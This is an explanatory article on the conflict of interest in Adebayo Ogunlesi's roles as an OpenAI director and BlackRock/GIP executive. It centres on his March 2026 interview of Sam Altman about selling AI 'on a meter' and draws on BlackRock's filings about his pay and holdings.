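# Adebayo Ogunlesi's two roles in the March 2026 Altman interview at BlackRock's infrastructure summit

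## The summit, the interviewer and the two companies

Adebayo Ogunlesi, a Nigerian-born lawyer and banker, runs Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm that buys infrastructure such as power plants, ports and data centers. GIP is part of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Since January 2025 Ogunlesi has also sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 11 March 2026 he interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a conference that BlackRock and GIP hosted in Washington. Altman told the audience that people would buy AI on a meter, as they buy electricity or water.

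Part of the AI business already works this way. Developers often bill by the token, the unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces. A short English word is usually one token. Producing tokens takes compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power needed to train and run AI models. Firms like GIP help pay for the buildings and power supply, which must be funded years before customers pay for the tokens.

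Ogunlesi is the head of GIP, a BlackRock executive and a director of OpenAI. He therefore has roles at both the company that needs compute and a firm that finances it. This raises the possibility of a conflict of interest, where a person's duty to one party could be swayed by an interest in, or a duty to, another. Having such a conflict does not imply misconduct, because a person can handle it properly. It is less clear how much an interview between Ogunlesi and Altman can reveal about the financial ties between AI developers and the investors who fund data centers.

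### The summit

The interview took place on 11 March. BlackRock's write-up of the event, *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, gives that date, as does the press release the company issued beforehand. Some later accounts wrongly date the interview to 13 March or to May.

BlackRock and GIP held the summit in partnership with Semafor, a news outlet. In its press release, BlackRock (2025) named Ogunlesi and Larry Fink, BlackRock's chairman and chief executive, as co-hosts. Ogunlesi was therefore both Altman's interviewer and one of his hosts. (The release is dated 10 February 2025, which must be a slip for 2026, because a footnote cites labor statistics last modified in August 2025.)

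Attendance was by invitation. The 21 speakers on the advance list included three members of the US cabinet (the secretaries of the interior, transportation and energy) and five senators from both parties. The list also included the heads of Chevron, UPS and the power company NextEra, the president of Meta, and the leaders of the Teamsters and the building trades unions. BlackRock described the summit as a "widely attended event" under congressional and executive ethics laws. Broadly, officials may attend such events for free, even though the gift rules would otherwise forbid it.

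Altman was not on the advance list. Neither was Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, whom BlackRock quoted afterwards, so he was probably just booked late.

The summit's theme was the need to build. BlackRock wrote that aging systems, the electrification of the economy and the demands of AI would together require roughly $10 trillion of investment. It gave no time span or method for that figure, and it earns fees on money that investors commit to infrastructure, so the figure is best read as the host's sales pitch. BlackRock also announced a $100 million philanthropic program that day to train workers in the skilled trades. David McCormick, a senator from Pennsylvania, was less upbeat than other speakers. He said that people were afraid for their jobs and of data centers "showing up in their backyards", and that industry and politicians had explained the matter terribly.

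BlackRock highlighted a remark about infrastructure from Altman's session: "It's so expensive, you need so much of it." He added that a company has to commit to it far in advance. BlackRock did not say who interviewed him; Ogunlesi's name comes from the transcript and press reports.

### BlackRock, GIP and infrastructure funds

BlackRock invests other people's money for a fee. It reported $11.5 trillion under management in its results for the third quarter of 2024. Most of that is in shares and bonds, which the owner can usually sell within a day. GIP manages infrastructure funds, which pool money from pension funds and other investors to buy long-lived assets such as power plants, ports and data centers. The investors typically tie up their money for ten years or more, while the manager chooses the assets, oversees them and eventually sells them.

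Infrastructure investors typically buy utilities because households have to keep paying their bills. According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Trump admin greenlights BlackRock utility expansion amid rate hikes* (2026), BlackRock has secured utilities that serve nearly 9 million people in just over a year. The group, which campaigns against such deals, complains that the expansion has come alongside a push for double-digit rate increases. Data centers appeal to infrastructure investors for a similar reason, if the tenant signs a long lease and can keep paying.

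A fund manager usually earns a management fee, which is a yearly percentage of the money in the fund, and a share of the profits, called carried interest. The manager normally collects the profit share only after the investors have received a minimum return. Terms vary from fund to fund, but a fee of 1.5%, a minimum return of 8% a year and a profit share of 20% are close to industry custom. If investors put $10 billion into a fund on those terms, the manager collects $150 million a year however the fund performs. If the fund sells its assets after five years for $16 billion, the profit is $6 billion, ignoring fees. The sale price exceeds the investors' minimum of about $14.7 billion, so under a common arrangement the manager takes a fifth of the whole profit, $1.2 billion, and the investors keep $14.8 billion. If the assets had sold for $14 billion, the manager would have received no profit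 share.

So a manager gains from raising larger funds, and gains much more if the assets rise in value. A data center is worth roughly what its tenants will pay over the years, so a fund that leases to AI companies benefits if they remain able to pay. BlackRock also calls itself a fiduciary to its asset management clients, meaning it is bound to put their interests first. A data center lease with a low rent and an easy exit would be good for OpenAI but worse for the investors in a fund that owned the building.

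Published figures for GIP's size differ because they measure different things. When BlackRock bought GIP, the firm managed $116 billion of client assets, of which $70 billion paid fees. BlackRock (2024) put the combined infrastructure business, which kept the GIP name and Ogunlesi as its leader, at about $170 billion. By the time of the summit's press release, the total had passed $189 billion. That is a small share of the trillions BlackRock manages, but funds like GIP's generally charge far higher fees than index funds.

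### OpenAI's foundation, company and directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced this one on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company has shareholders and seeks profit, but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than them.

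The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, adds that the nonprofit board has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

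Directors generally leave daily management to the chief executive, but they hire that person, set their pay, approve the largest contracts and financings, and can dismiss them after losing confidence in them. OpenAI's board removed Altman on those grounds in November 2023 and took him back within days. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also govern a charity that plans to give away billions of dollars. When Ogunlesi questioned Altman on stage in March 2026, he was questioning an executive whom he and the other directors are responsible for overseeing.

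How well this works is a matter of dispute, because much the same people govern both bodies. As of June 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members. Altman was one. OpenAI described the other seven as independent:

- Bret Taylor, the chair, who runs the AI startup Sierra
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation
- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University
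- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency
- Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony
- Ogunlesi

All but Kolter also had a vote on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across both bodies, and attends the company's board as an observer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and offered the opinion that the members largely defer to Altman. The overlap is documented, and it gives Ogunlesi duties to a charity and to the company it controls, in addition to his duties at BlackRock.

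### How Ogunlesi came to sit on both boards

Ogunlesi studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, then law and business at Harvard. He clerked for US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall and practiced law at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. He then spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, where he ran global investment banking from 2002 to 2004 and later became executive vice chairman. In 2006 he and several partners founded GIP. He has also been lead director of Goldman Sachs, and by early 2025 he sat on the boards of a golf company, an oil producer and a port operator. Large banks and boards constantly face conflicts of interest, so he has dealt with them many times.

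Ogunlesi took up his two present directorships within four months of GIP's sale to BlackRock, which was announced in January 2024 and completed on 1 October. *BlackRock closes acquisition of Global Infrastructure Partners* (Persall, 2024), citing the trade publication Alternatives Watch, put the price at $3 billion in cash and about 12 million BlackRock shares. The shares gave GIP's former owners, including Ogunlesi, a stake in BlackRock as a whole.

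In November 2024 BlackRock elected Ogunlesi to its own board, which then had 17 members, 14 of them independent. He was not one of the 14, because he is a senior managing director of the firm and a member of its global executive committee. OpenAI does count him as independent. The two labels are compatible because each company judges independence by a director's ties to itself. A director whom OpenAI calls independent can therefore work for a company with an interest in AI infrastructure.

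OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi to its board on 14 January 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) cited his expertise in "corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy" and expected his advice to be invaluable during "the global transformation of AI infrastructure". Ogunlesi said that investment in infrastructure would be key to unlocking AI's potential. OpenAI disclosed his job at GIP, his rank at BlackRock and his seat on BlackRock's board, but did not mention how it would handle a decision in which BlackRock had a stake. The appointment makes obvious business sense, since a company about to spend heavily on data centers would want a director who knows how investors finance them. But people with that knowledge tend to work for the investors, so OpenAI's reason for choosing Ogunlesi is largely also the source of the possible conflict.

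The interview took place fourteen months later, and OpenAI's board has grown since. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. On 21 July it named two bank chief executives to the boards of both the Foundation and the company: David Vélez of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince of BNY, an American custody bank. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for public investors, with a listing possible as soon as 2027. A month before the appointments, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) had described Ogunlesi as the board's expert on finance and investing. Now that the board includes two bankers, it can more easily judge a financing deal if he withdraws from the discussion.

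He is very probably still a director in December 2026. OpenAI listed him as one in June, and the OpenAI Foundation mentioned no departures when it announced the two bankers' appointments in July or when it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September. If nobody has left, the Foundation's board has eleven members.

It is slightly less certain that Ogunlesi still votes on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that a second Foundation director would give up their vote there and become an observer, as Kolter had, within a year of the restructuring. Christiano joined as an observer, which appears to fill the second observer position and would let Ogunlesi keep his vote.

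## What the transcript and the press reports show

The fullest public record of the conversation is a transcript from Rev, a transcription company. *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* covers about 31 minutes and labels the speakers only as "Interviewer" and "Interviewee". It starts partway through one of Altman's answers, so it lacks the introductions, the natural place to disclose that the interviewer sits on OpenAI's board. It is unknown whether anyone told the audience.

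A fuller recording probably exists, since DirecTV lists a program in which Altman speaks, *Gov. Whitmer D-MI & Energy Secy. Wright at BlackRock Infrastructure Summit*. Two written accounts also include remarks made before the transcript starts. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026), reports Altman's view that AI had recently crossed a threshold into "major economic utility". TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a web summary that credits the channel DRM News, includes his complaint that the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) "has ceased to have much meaning". Judging by these remarks, the missing minutes were mostly about what AI can do, and probably not about money.

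### Selling AI by the meter

The line about meters came in an answer about revenue. Ogunlesi said he had often heard Altman say that "compute is revenues" and asked him to explain. Altman began by saying that the business of OpenAI and "every other model provider" was going to look like selling tokens.

Altman then explained why some tokens would cost more than others. Bigger models cost more to run, and so do models that reason more before they answer. A customer might want a model that works constantly in the background, or might pay less for one that runs only when needed. At the high end, he imagined a model's work on a single valuable problem costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions.

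Altman then made the comparison that made the headlines. "We see a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water," he said, and people would buy it from OpenAI "on a meter" for whatever purpose they liked. He expected demand to keep climbing. If OpenAI had too little compute to meet it, either the company would have nothing to sell to some customers, the price would rise until AI "kind of goes to rich people", or society would ration it through "central planning decisions". He thought such decisions almost always went badly and that the best answer was to "just flood the market".

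This is a reasonable description of a shortage, but it omits that high prices also draw in new suppliers and push customers toward cheaper models, which partly corrects the shortage. If developers build too much and the customers do not come, somebody has to bear the loss. Infrastructure investors, including Altman's hosts, are among those who take that risk, so his hosts sell part of the solution to the problem he described.

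He does not seem to have tailored the argument to them, though. In June he told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI wanted to deliver "prosperity through abundance of A.I.", and that more compute meant cheaper services and smarter models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had made a similar case in January at the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. According to the session transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), she called compute "the binding constraint" and said that with more of it OpenAI would have had more products and more revenue.

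Friar's remarks also help clarify what "on a meter" can mean. She listed subscriptions, business licenses, prepaid credits, shopping and advertising as ways for OpenAI to earn money, and said that 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Altman mentioned advertising at the summit too, as an example of OpenAI doing things that "look weird". So he was probably describing what AI companies produce, however customers pay for it. International Business Times UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* went too far in reporting that people would buy AI by the unit "rather than through subscriptions", since Altman did not say in the published transcript that subscriptions would end.

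### "Too cheap to meter"

About a minute before he described selling AI on a meter, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He acknowledged that this was an old phrase from the energy industry and that it "didn't quite work" there.

The phrase goes back to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in New York in September 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He also predicted the end of regional famines and much longer lives. People still argue about whether he meant nuclear fission, which powers today's reactors, or fusion, which the United States was then researching in secret. Electricity companies continued to meter power. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but the plants are very expensive to build, and customers had to pay for them.

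Taken literally, Altman's two statements conflict. A seller with a meter charges for every unit, but when a product is too cheap to meter, measuring each customer's use costs more than it is worth, so the seller charges a flat fee or nothing.

The conflict mostly disappears if Altman uses "too cheap to meter" to mean only "very cheap", since something can be both cheap and metered, as tap water is. He has used the phrase that way before. In July 2024 he announced GPT-4o mini, a small model, as a step "towards intelligence too cheap to meter", and gave its price per million tokens in the same post.

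The two statements could also describe different customers. Friar said at Davos that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $33 per million tokens, while the newer and smaller GPT-5 mini cost nine cents. At that lower price, a 1,000-token answer costs less than a hundredth of a cent, too little to bill for separately, but an AI agent that uses a billion tokens costs $90, which is worth billing for. OpenAI already charges roughly this way. Most people use ChatGPT for free or for a flat monthly fee, while software developers pay by the token.

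Scarcity is a more serious obstacle. When compute is short, one customer's use displaces another's, and the seller needs a meter or a usage cap to ration it. OpenAI could offer unmetered AI to heavy users only if it had spare capacity, and Altman said the company had always been "capacity constrained". Most plausibly, then, he expects AI to be metered until there are enough data centers to make it abundant.

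That order matters to the people who finance the data centers. If the price of a token falls by 90%, customers must buy ten times as many tokens to keep revenue level. Altman expects them to buy far more than that. If he is wrong, the public would still get cheap AI, but the data centers' owners could have tenants who struggle to pay rent.

### What Ogunlesi asked

Ogunlesi covered a lot of ground in half an hour, in roughly this order:

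| Subject | What he asked |
| --- | --- |
| Altman's own work | How much Altman relies on AI agents |
| Fundraising | How the latest funding round changes OpenAI, and what the money is for |
| Compute | Whether "capacity constrained" refers to compute, and why compute is revenue |
| Data centers | How Stargate, OpenAI's building program, is going in the US and Abu Dhabi; what has been pleasant and what has been hard |
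| Power | Whether Altman is optimistic about finding enough |
| Chips | Why OpenAI is designing its own, how running a model differs from training one, and whether the project is going well |
| Skilled labor | What OpenAI had agreed with the building trades unions that morning |
| Other countries | Whether the US is ahead of China, how India is using AI, and where the US is most vulnerable |
| Society | What "democratic" AI means, how AI will affect productivity, and whether people are thinking about these problems in the right way |

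Most of these questions asked Altman to describe or explain something. Some, such as the request to explain training and inference (running a trained model), were useful to an audience of utility executives and union leaders. Others were simply friendly. Ogunlesi twice asked whether Altman was "optimistic", and responded to the news about the chip with "Fantastic".

Ogunlesi's question about fundraising was the closest he came to a hard one. OpenAI had announced a $110 billion round two weeks earlier. Ogunlesi had asked ChatGPT how that compared with the largest public share offering ever, by the oil company Saudi Aramco, and learned that it was about four times as large. He then passed on a question somebody had asked him: "what are we spending all that money on?" Altman's reply included the line about costly infrastructure that BlackRock later quoted, and he added that OpenAI had to spend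 heavily "in advance of revenue". Ogunlesi then asked whether Altman's phrase "capacity constrained" referred to compute, though an obvious follow-up would have been how far in advance OpenAI had to spend, and what would happen if the revenue came late.

Ogunlesi also didn't follow up on other points. He asked about Stargate in both the United States and Abu Dhabi, but Altman talked only about the site in Abilene, Texas, and Ogunlesi did not return to Abu Dhabi. On power, Altman was confident only "in the long term". For the years before that, he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency that would allow time to build. He added that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had already fallen about 1,000-fold since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which he thought had come out 16 months earlier. An investor in data centers might well wonder whether gains like that could leave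 the world with too many of them, but Ogunlesi moved on to chips without asking.

Altman's answer about China could have led to a similar question. He said the scientific principles behind AI would soon be common knowledge and would "fit on a T-shirt". Companies would differ, perhaps most of all, in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". This is a strong claim, and good news for a firm that sells infrastructure. But if everyone knows how to build a capable model, competition could push down the price of tokens and make it harder for any one developer to pay for the infrastructure it rents.

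Altman's evidence for growing demand was mostly anecdotal. He described Indian companies that refused to let him leave the room until he agreed to reserve capacity for them, and said that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had grown about tenfold in India within months. When Ogunlesi asked whether American customers were different, Altman said they were heading the same way but seemed a little behind.

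In the published part of the conversation, Ogunlesi did not ask how OpenAI would pay for its data center commitments, which Business Insider's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* (2026) put at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. He also did not raise the planned expansion of Stargate in Texas, which OpenAI had just backed out of because of financing problems, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He did not mention what BlackRock stood to gain from OpenAI's growth. Most people in the room must have known that GIP invests in infrastructure, since it was one of the hosts, but neither man discussed whether BlackRock's funds might end up owning the buildings that OpenAI needs.

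### How "we" changed sides

Ogunlesi was open about his tie to OpenAI and used "we" to mean the company. Early in the transcript he asked Altman about the artificial intelligence "that we are developing at OpenAI". He then said that "we signed a big contract with Amazon" and that "we're building our own chip". Later he asked whether Indian customers were different "from when we talk to customers in the US".

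About 16 minutes in, after Altman described the agreement with the building trades unions, Ogunlesi told him that "we at BlackRock share that view". He immediately went on to ask about competition with China, this time using "we" to mean the United States. He was also inconsistent about OpenAI, saying "you announced" when he turned to Stargate. The shifts look like the habits of someone in several organizations, and there is no sign that he planned them.

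In the published part of the interview, Ogunlesi never stated his position at OpenAI. An attentive listener could have inferred from his use of "we" that he had a role at both companies. But this was poor disclosure, because an employee, an adviser or an enthusiastic shareholder might also say "we", and listeners could not tell from it that Ogunlesi is one of the people responsible for supervising Altman.

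The transcript also does not show why he chose his questions or whether he and Altman had agreed on them in advance. He may have wanted to present OpenAI well to people who could finance it or remove obstacles to its plans. He may just have been polite to a guest, as hosts of business conferences usually are. He may also have avoided OpenAI's finances because directors see confidential figures, and a careless question from one of them could reveal something or alarm lenders. In that case, the dual role would have made the interview softer without any favoritism on his part.

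### How other interviewers approached the same subjects

CNBC's David Faber interviewed Altman on 1 June 2026 at a data center site in Saline, Michigan. Faber put the cost of the site at $16 billion for development and buildings, plus at least $30 billion for what would go inside. He then asked whether the money would earn the necessary return "for both OpenAI and for all the people financing this deal". Nobody asked this question in the published part of the BlackRock interview, although the audience included people who finance such deals.

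Altman told CNBC he was "very confident" because demand and revenue were both growing. When Faber pointed out that the price of tokens kept falling, Altman answered that demand for tokens was growing faster than the price was dropping. Ogunlesi had not pursued this issue when Altman described the 1,000-fold fall in costs.

Faber also raised companies' complaints that their AI bills were "going through the roof" and that they could not tell which part of the spending was worthwhile. Altman called this the fairest criticism of AI at the time and guessed that companies would manage the problem much better within a year or two. It is a weakness in what he had described in March, because a household knows roughly what it gets for its electricity, while a business that cannot tell what its tokens achieve may decide to buy fewer.

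The Davos panel on 21 January is also a useful comparison because executives from BlackRock and OpenAI took questions from an outside moderator, Jessica Lessin, the founder of the technology publication The Information. The panelists included Friar and BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, who each spoke for one company. When Goldstein called AI infrastructure "a generational capital opportunity", listeners could discount that as the view of a firm that raises money for it.

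Lessin asked Friar about "circular financing", in which a supplier or investor gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products. Lessin said she did not necessarily believe the criticism. Friar replied that the criticism implied the demand was not real. "That I completely refute," she said, and described how heavily people were using ChatGPT. But Lessin had asked about risk in the system, which real demand does not remove. If suppliers, lenders and customers depend on one another, trouble at one company can spread to the rest even when its products are popular. Lessin moved on without pressing the point.

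Lessin also told Friar that competitors thought OpenAI had turned to advertising early and "must need the money". At the summit, Altman raised advertising himself, and Ogunlesi did not pursue it. Lessin also asked the panel whether much more efficient models would reduce the need for data centers. Michael Intrator, who runs the computing company CoreWeave, said the opposite had happened. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could build a capable model, he said, his customers called to demand more chips. Intrator may be right, but he sells computing power, and everyone else on the panel also stood to gain from growing demand.

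The toughest question came from Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm, Altimeter Capital, owns OpenAI shares. On his podcast in late 2025, he asked Altman how a company with about $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman, visibly annoyed, said revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. He then said revenue was growing steeply and OpenAI was betting it would continue to.

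Gerstner's example shows that an interviewer with a financial interest can still ask a hard question. The interest may even be a reason to ask one, since an investor stands to lose money if the answer is bad. As an outsider, Gerstner has to get some of his answers in public, but Ogunlesi is a director, so he can question Altman in the boardroom and must usually keep the answers to himself. Ogunlesi also hosted the event. His mild questions on stage are therefore weak evidence about how firmly he oversees Altman in private.

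A different interviewer would probably have asked Altman harder questions on 11 March, but it is less clear that the audience would have learned much more. Faber and Gerstner both asked him directly about the money, and he told both that he was confident demand would grow. He did not tell either of them when each payment falls due or what OpenAI would do if revenue fell short. On CNBC, he also said that OpenAI was not focused on the timing of a stock market listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one that same month.

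### Press coverage and criticism

Coverage of the interview mostly concerned Altman's vision. Gizmodo published the sharpest criticism, writing that the metering remark evoked the "nightmarish image" of someone unable to pay an intelligence bill. It also said "too cheap to meter" was a bold phrase from a man whose industry people blame for rising electricity prices. Altman had raised that complaint himself near the end of the interview, when he told Ogunlesi that AI was "not very popular" in the United States and that data centers were "getting blamed for electricity price hikes".

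Gizmodo reversed the order of the two famous quotations. It reported that Altman described the meter and then "expanded on this idea" by saying that AI should be too cheap to meter. In the transcript, Altman states the goal of abundance first and mentions the meter later, in his answer about revenue. Gizmodo's order makes the talk of abundance look like an attempt to soften the metering remark.

Gizmodo objected more broadly that calling AI a utility amounts to a tacit admission that it will need government subsidies. It noted that Altman and Friar had earlier suggested that the government might stand behind the industry's investments, remarks they later walked back. The inference is a stretch, because most Americans buy their power from private companies that recover their costs through customers' bills, at prices that regulators approve. If Altman's comparison implies anything unstated,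 price regulation is the more natural reading, though he did not suggest it at the summit. He said that AI companies were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role" and that society should agree on the rules for using AI through the democratic process.

Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) focused on the warning that scarce AI would go to the rich. It said "flood the market" seemingly meant that the flood should come through OpenAI. Altman's remark that people would buy AI "from us" gives this reading some support. But he also said that every other developer would be selling tokens, and in June he told CNBC he was confident AI would not be a winner-take-all business.

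Lichtenberg's Fortune article gave metering only a sentence near the end. It led with Altman's remark that the balance between labor and capital changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI models. It also covered his warning that the next few years would bring "a painful adjustment". Other coverage gave these remarks less attention, though they may matter more to most people than how they will pay for tokens.

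None of these critics objected to who was asking the questions. The reports varied a good deal in what they told readers about him:

| Account | Interviewer | OpenAI board seat mentioned? | GIP or BlackRock post mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gizmodo | Ogunlesi | Yes | No |
| Blaze Media | Ogunlesi | No | Yes |
| Lichtenberg, for Fortune | No name | No | No |
| Business Insider's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* | No name | No | No |
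| International Business Times UK | No name | No | No |
| TeamDay | Larry Fink (wrong) | Yes, but for Fink | Yes, but for Fink |

Only two of the six accounts correctly named Ogunlesi as the interviewer, and each gave only one of his two roles. Gizmodo identified him as an OpenAI director without mentioning that he works for BlackRock, the summit's host. Blaze Media called him a BlackRock executive but left out that he helps oversee Altman. Most of the other accounts gave readers no reason to think about the interviewer.

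TeamDay came closest to describing both roles, but attributed them to Fink, calling him "BlackRock CEO and OpenAI board member". Fink is not on OpenAI's board. The writer may have heard the interviewer say "we" of both companies and assumed he was Fink, BlackRock's best-known executive. Or someone may have mentioned the board seat in the missing introduction. TeamDay also got the name of the event wrong, so its account is poor evidence for either explanation.

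BlackRock's event page did not mention the connection between the two men either. It listed Ogunlesi as head of GIP and, further down, Altman as head of OpenAI. This is weak evidence that BlackRock wanted to conceal the link, because speaker lists normally give a person's main job and BlackRock described the other speakers in the same way. OpenAI had publicly announced Ogunlesi's appointment, so any reporter could have found both positions in a few minutes. But most people who read about the interview would have had to look them up.

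## What company filings say about Ogunlesi's two positions

BlackRock is a listed company, so it has to tell shareholders a good deal about its directors. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026 and has to publish much less. The public therefore knows fairly well what Ogunlesi earns and owns at BlackRock, but knows very little about the terms on which he serves OpenAI.

### BlackRock's proxy statement

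Each year, a listed US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the directors up for election. BlackRock's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) is dated 10 April, a month after the summit. Ogunlesi's biography in it mentions his board seats at "OpenAI Inc." and a port operator in the same sentence.

OpenAI, Inc. was the nonprofit's legal name before the restructuring. BlackRock did not separately list Ogunlesi's seat on the board of the for-profit company, which buys the compute. The entry is probably out of date, but the omitted seat is where a conflict with BlackRock is more likely to arise.

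BlackRock classed 16 of its 19 director nominees as independent. The other three were Fink, BlackRock's president Robert Kapito, and Ogunlesi. Ogunlesi sits on none of the board's five committees, so he does not help to approve his own related-person transactions, which the nominating and governance committee reviews. These are deals above $120,000 between BlackRock and its directors, executives, large owners or their families.

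Ogunlesi controls a company that leases an aircraft to GIP, and BlackRock took over the lease when it bought GIP. His business flights under this lease cost BlackRock $6.0 million in 2025. He pays for his personal flights under a separate lease. BlackRock disclosed only one other specific item, the employment of another director's daughter, who earned about £112,500.

The section on related transactions does not mention OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that BlackRock and OpenAI do no business together. BlackRock's policy covers deals in which BlackRock or a subsidiary takes part and a director has a material interest. GIP mostly invests through funds, and BlackRock does not explain when it treats a fund's deal as its own. For example, funds that BlackRock manages have bought OpenAI shares, and the section does not mention those purchases.

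A deal with Saudi Aramco shows how much can fall outside these disclosures. In August 2025, investors led by GIP agreed to an $11 billion deal for some of Aramco's gas facilities. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, sits on BlackRock's board. BlackRock classed him as independent and did not list the deal as a related-person transaction. It may have had good legal reasons for both decisions. Similarly, a GIP fund could presumably sign a large lease with OpenAI without BlackRock mentioning it in the proxy statement.

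### His pay and his shares

BlackRock paid Ogunlesi $4.04 million for 2025, made up of a $250,000 salary, a discretionary bonus of about $3.77 million and $19,012 in medical insurance premiums. He received nothing extra for serving as a director. BlackRock does not class him as an executive officer, so it would probably not have published his pay if he were not on the board.

That 2025 total includes no carried interest, the share of profits Ogunlesi is entitled to from certain GIP funds. BlackRock reports carried interest as pay only once it has paid it out. He may also invest his own money alongside some of the funds. BlackRock does not name the funds or estimate what he might eventually receive.

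His BlackRock shares are worth far more than his annual pay. On 31 March 2026 he owned 1,794,477 shares, or 1.16% of the company, worth $1.9 billion at the end-2025 price of about $1,070. That was about seven times as many shares as Fink owned, and 60% of all the shares held by BlackRock's directors and executive officers. At 2025 rates, those shares would pay about $37 million a year in dividends, roughly nine times his salary and bonus.

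He has kept nearly all of these shares. Discounting Cash Flows, a website that compiles company insiders' trading reports, shows that he gave away 28,550 of them, then worth about $30 million, in December 2025.

BlackRock wanted Ogunlesi to have a large stake in the company. When it announced the purchase of GIP, BlackRock said that paying mostly in shares would align GIP's leaders with its own shareholders. In BlackRock's *Third quarter 2025 earnings Larry Fink CNBC interview* (2025), Fink similarly described Ogunlesi and his team as "large BlackRock shareholders now".

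The shares give Ogunlesi a strong financial interest in BlackRock's success but little freedom to vote against its management. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Asset Management M&A Case Study*, a summary by GIP's law firm, each owner who sold had to agree to vote as BlackRock's board recommends.

### How BlackRock paid for GIP

The price had three parts, two of which BlackRock paid when the purchase closed on 1 October 2024: about $3 billion in cash and 6.9 million shares. It valued the shares at $5.9 billion, somewhat below the market price, because their sale was restricted for two years.

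The third part is contingent consideration, a later payment that depends on GIP meeting agreed targets. If it does, BlackRock will give the sellers between 4.0 million and 5.2 million more shares by the end of 2028. The "approximately 12 million shares" in the original announcement seem to include the maximum later payment, since 6.9 million plus 5.2 million is 12.1 million.

The targets very probably concern fundraising. BlackRock does not specify them in its accounts, but it says that its estimate of the payment's value is based on forecasts of how much money GIP will raise and when, on how much BlackRock's share price and the assets under management fluctuate, and on how closely the two move together.

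BlackRock's balance sheet shows a single figure for all the contingent payments it may owe. Apart from GIP, most of this relates to HPS, a private credit manager that BlackRock bought in July 2025. The notes to the accounts separate the two:

| Date | GIP | HPS | All purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $4.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $7.9 billion |

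BlackRock valued the GIP payment at $4.2 billion when the purchase closed. The value later rose to $4.8 billion, mostly because BlackRock's share price went up rather than because GIP was doing better than expected. BlackRock owes a number of shares, so the payment's value rises with the share price. Between the closing and the end of 2025, the share price rose by about 13% and the value of the payment by about 14%.

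The fall in the first half of 2026 probably has the same cause. BlackRock will make part of the HPS payment in units exchangeable for its shares. At the end of June it valued those units at roughly $930 each, which suggests its share price had dropped.

The accounts do not show how the sellers will divide the later payment. The shares Ogunlesi holds and those he gave away add up to about 26% of the 6.9 million shares that BlackRock issued at closing. If he is due the same proportion of the later payment, he would get between 1.1 million and 1.4 million shares, worth $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion at the price at the end of 2025. This rough estimate also assumes that all his shares came from the sale.

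BlackRock left this future payment out of its section on related transactions, perhaps because it had agreed to the terms before Ogunlesi joined the board. The payment could be more than 150 times the aircraft costs reported in that section.

### Could a deal with OpenAI change what he receives?

OpenAI's growth could affect Ogunlesi's wealth through the contingent payment, through BlackRock's share price and through carried interest.

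The sellers seem to get no contingent payment if GIP misses its targets, but 4.0 million shares if it only just meets them. Those shares were worth about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. In principle, one large investor in a GIP fund could determine which outcome occurs. OpenAI's effect would be less direct. It rents data centers and is not known to invest in GIP's funds, but a long lease with such a well-known tenant could make a data center fund easier to sell to pension funds.

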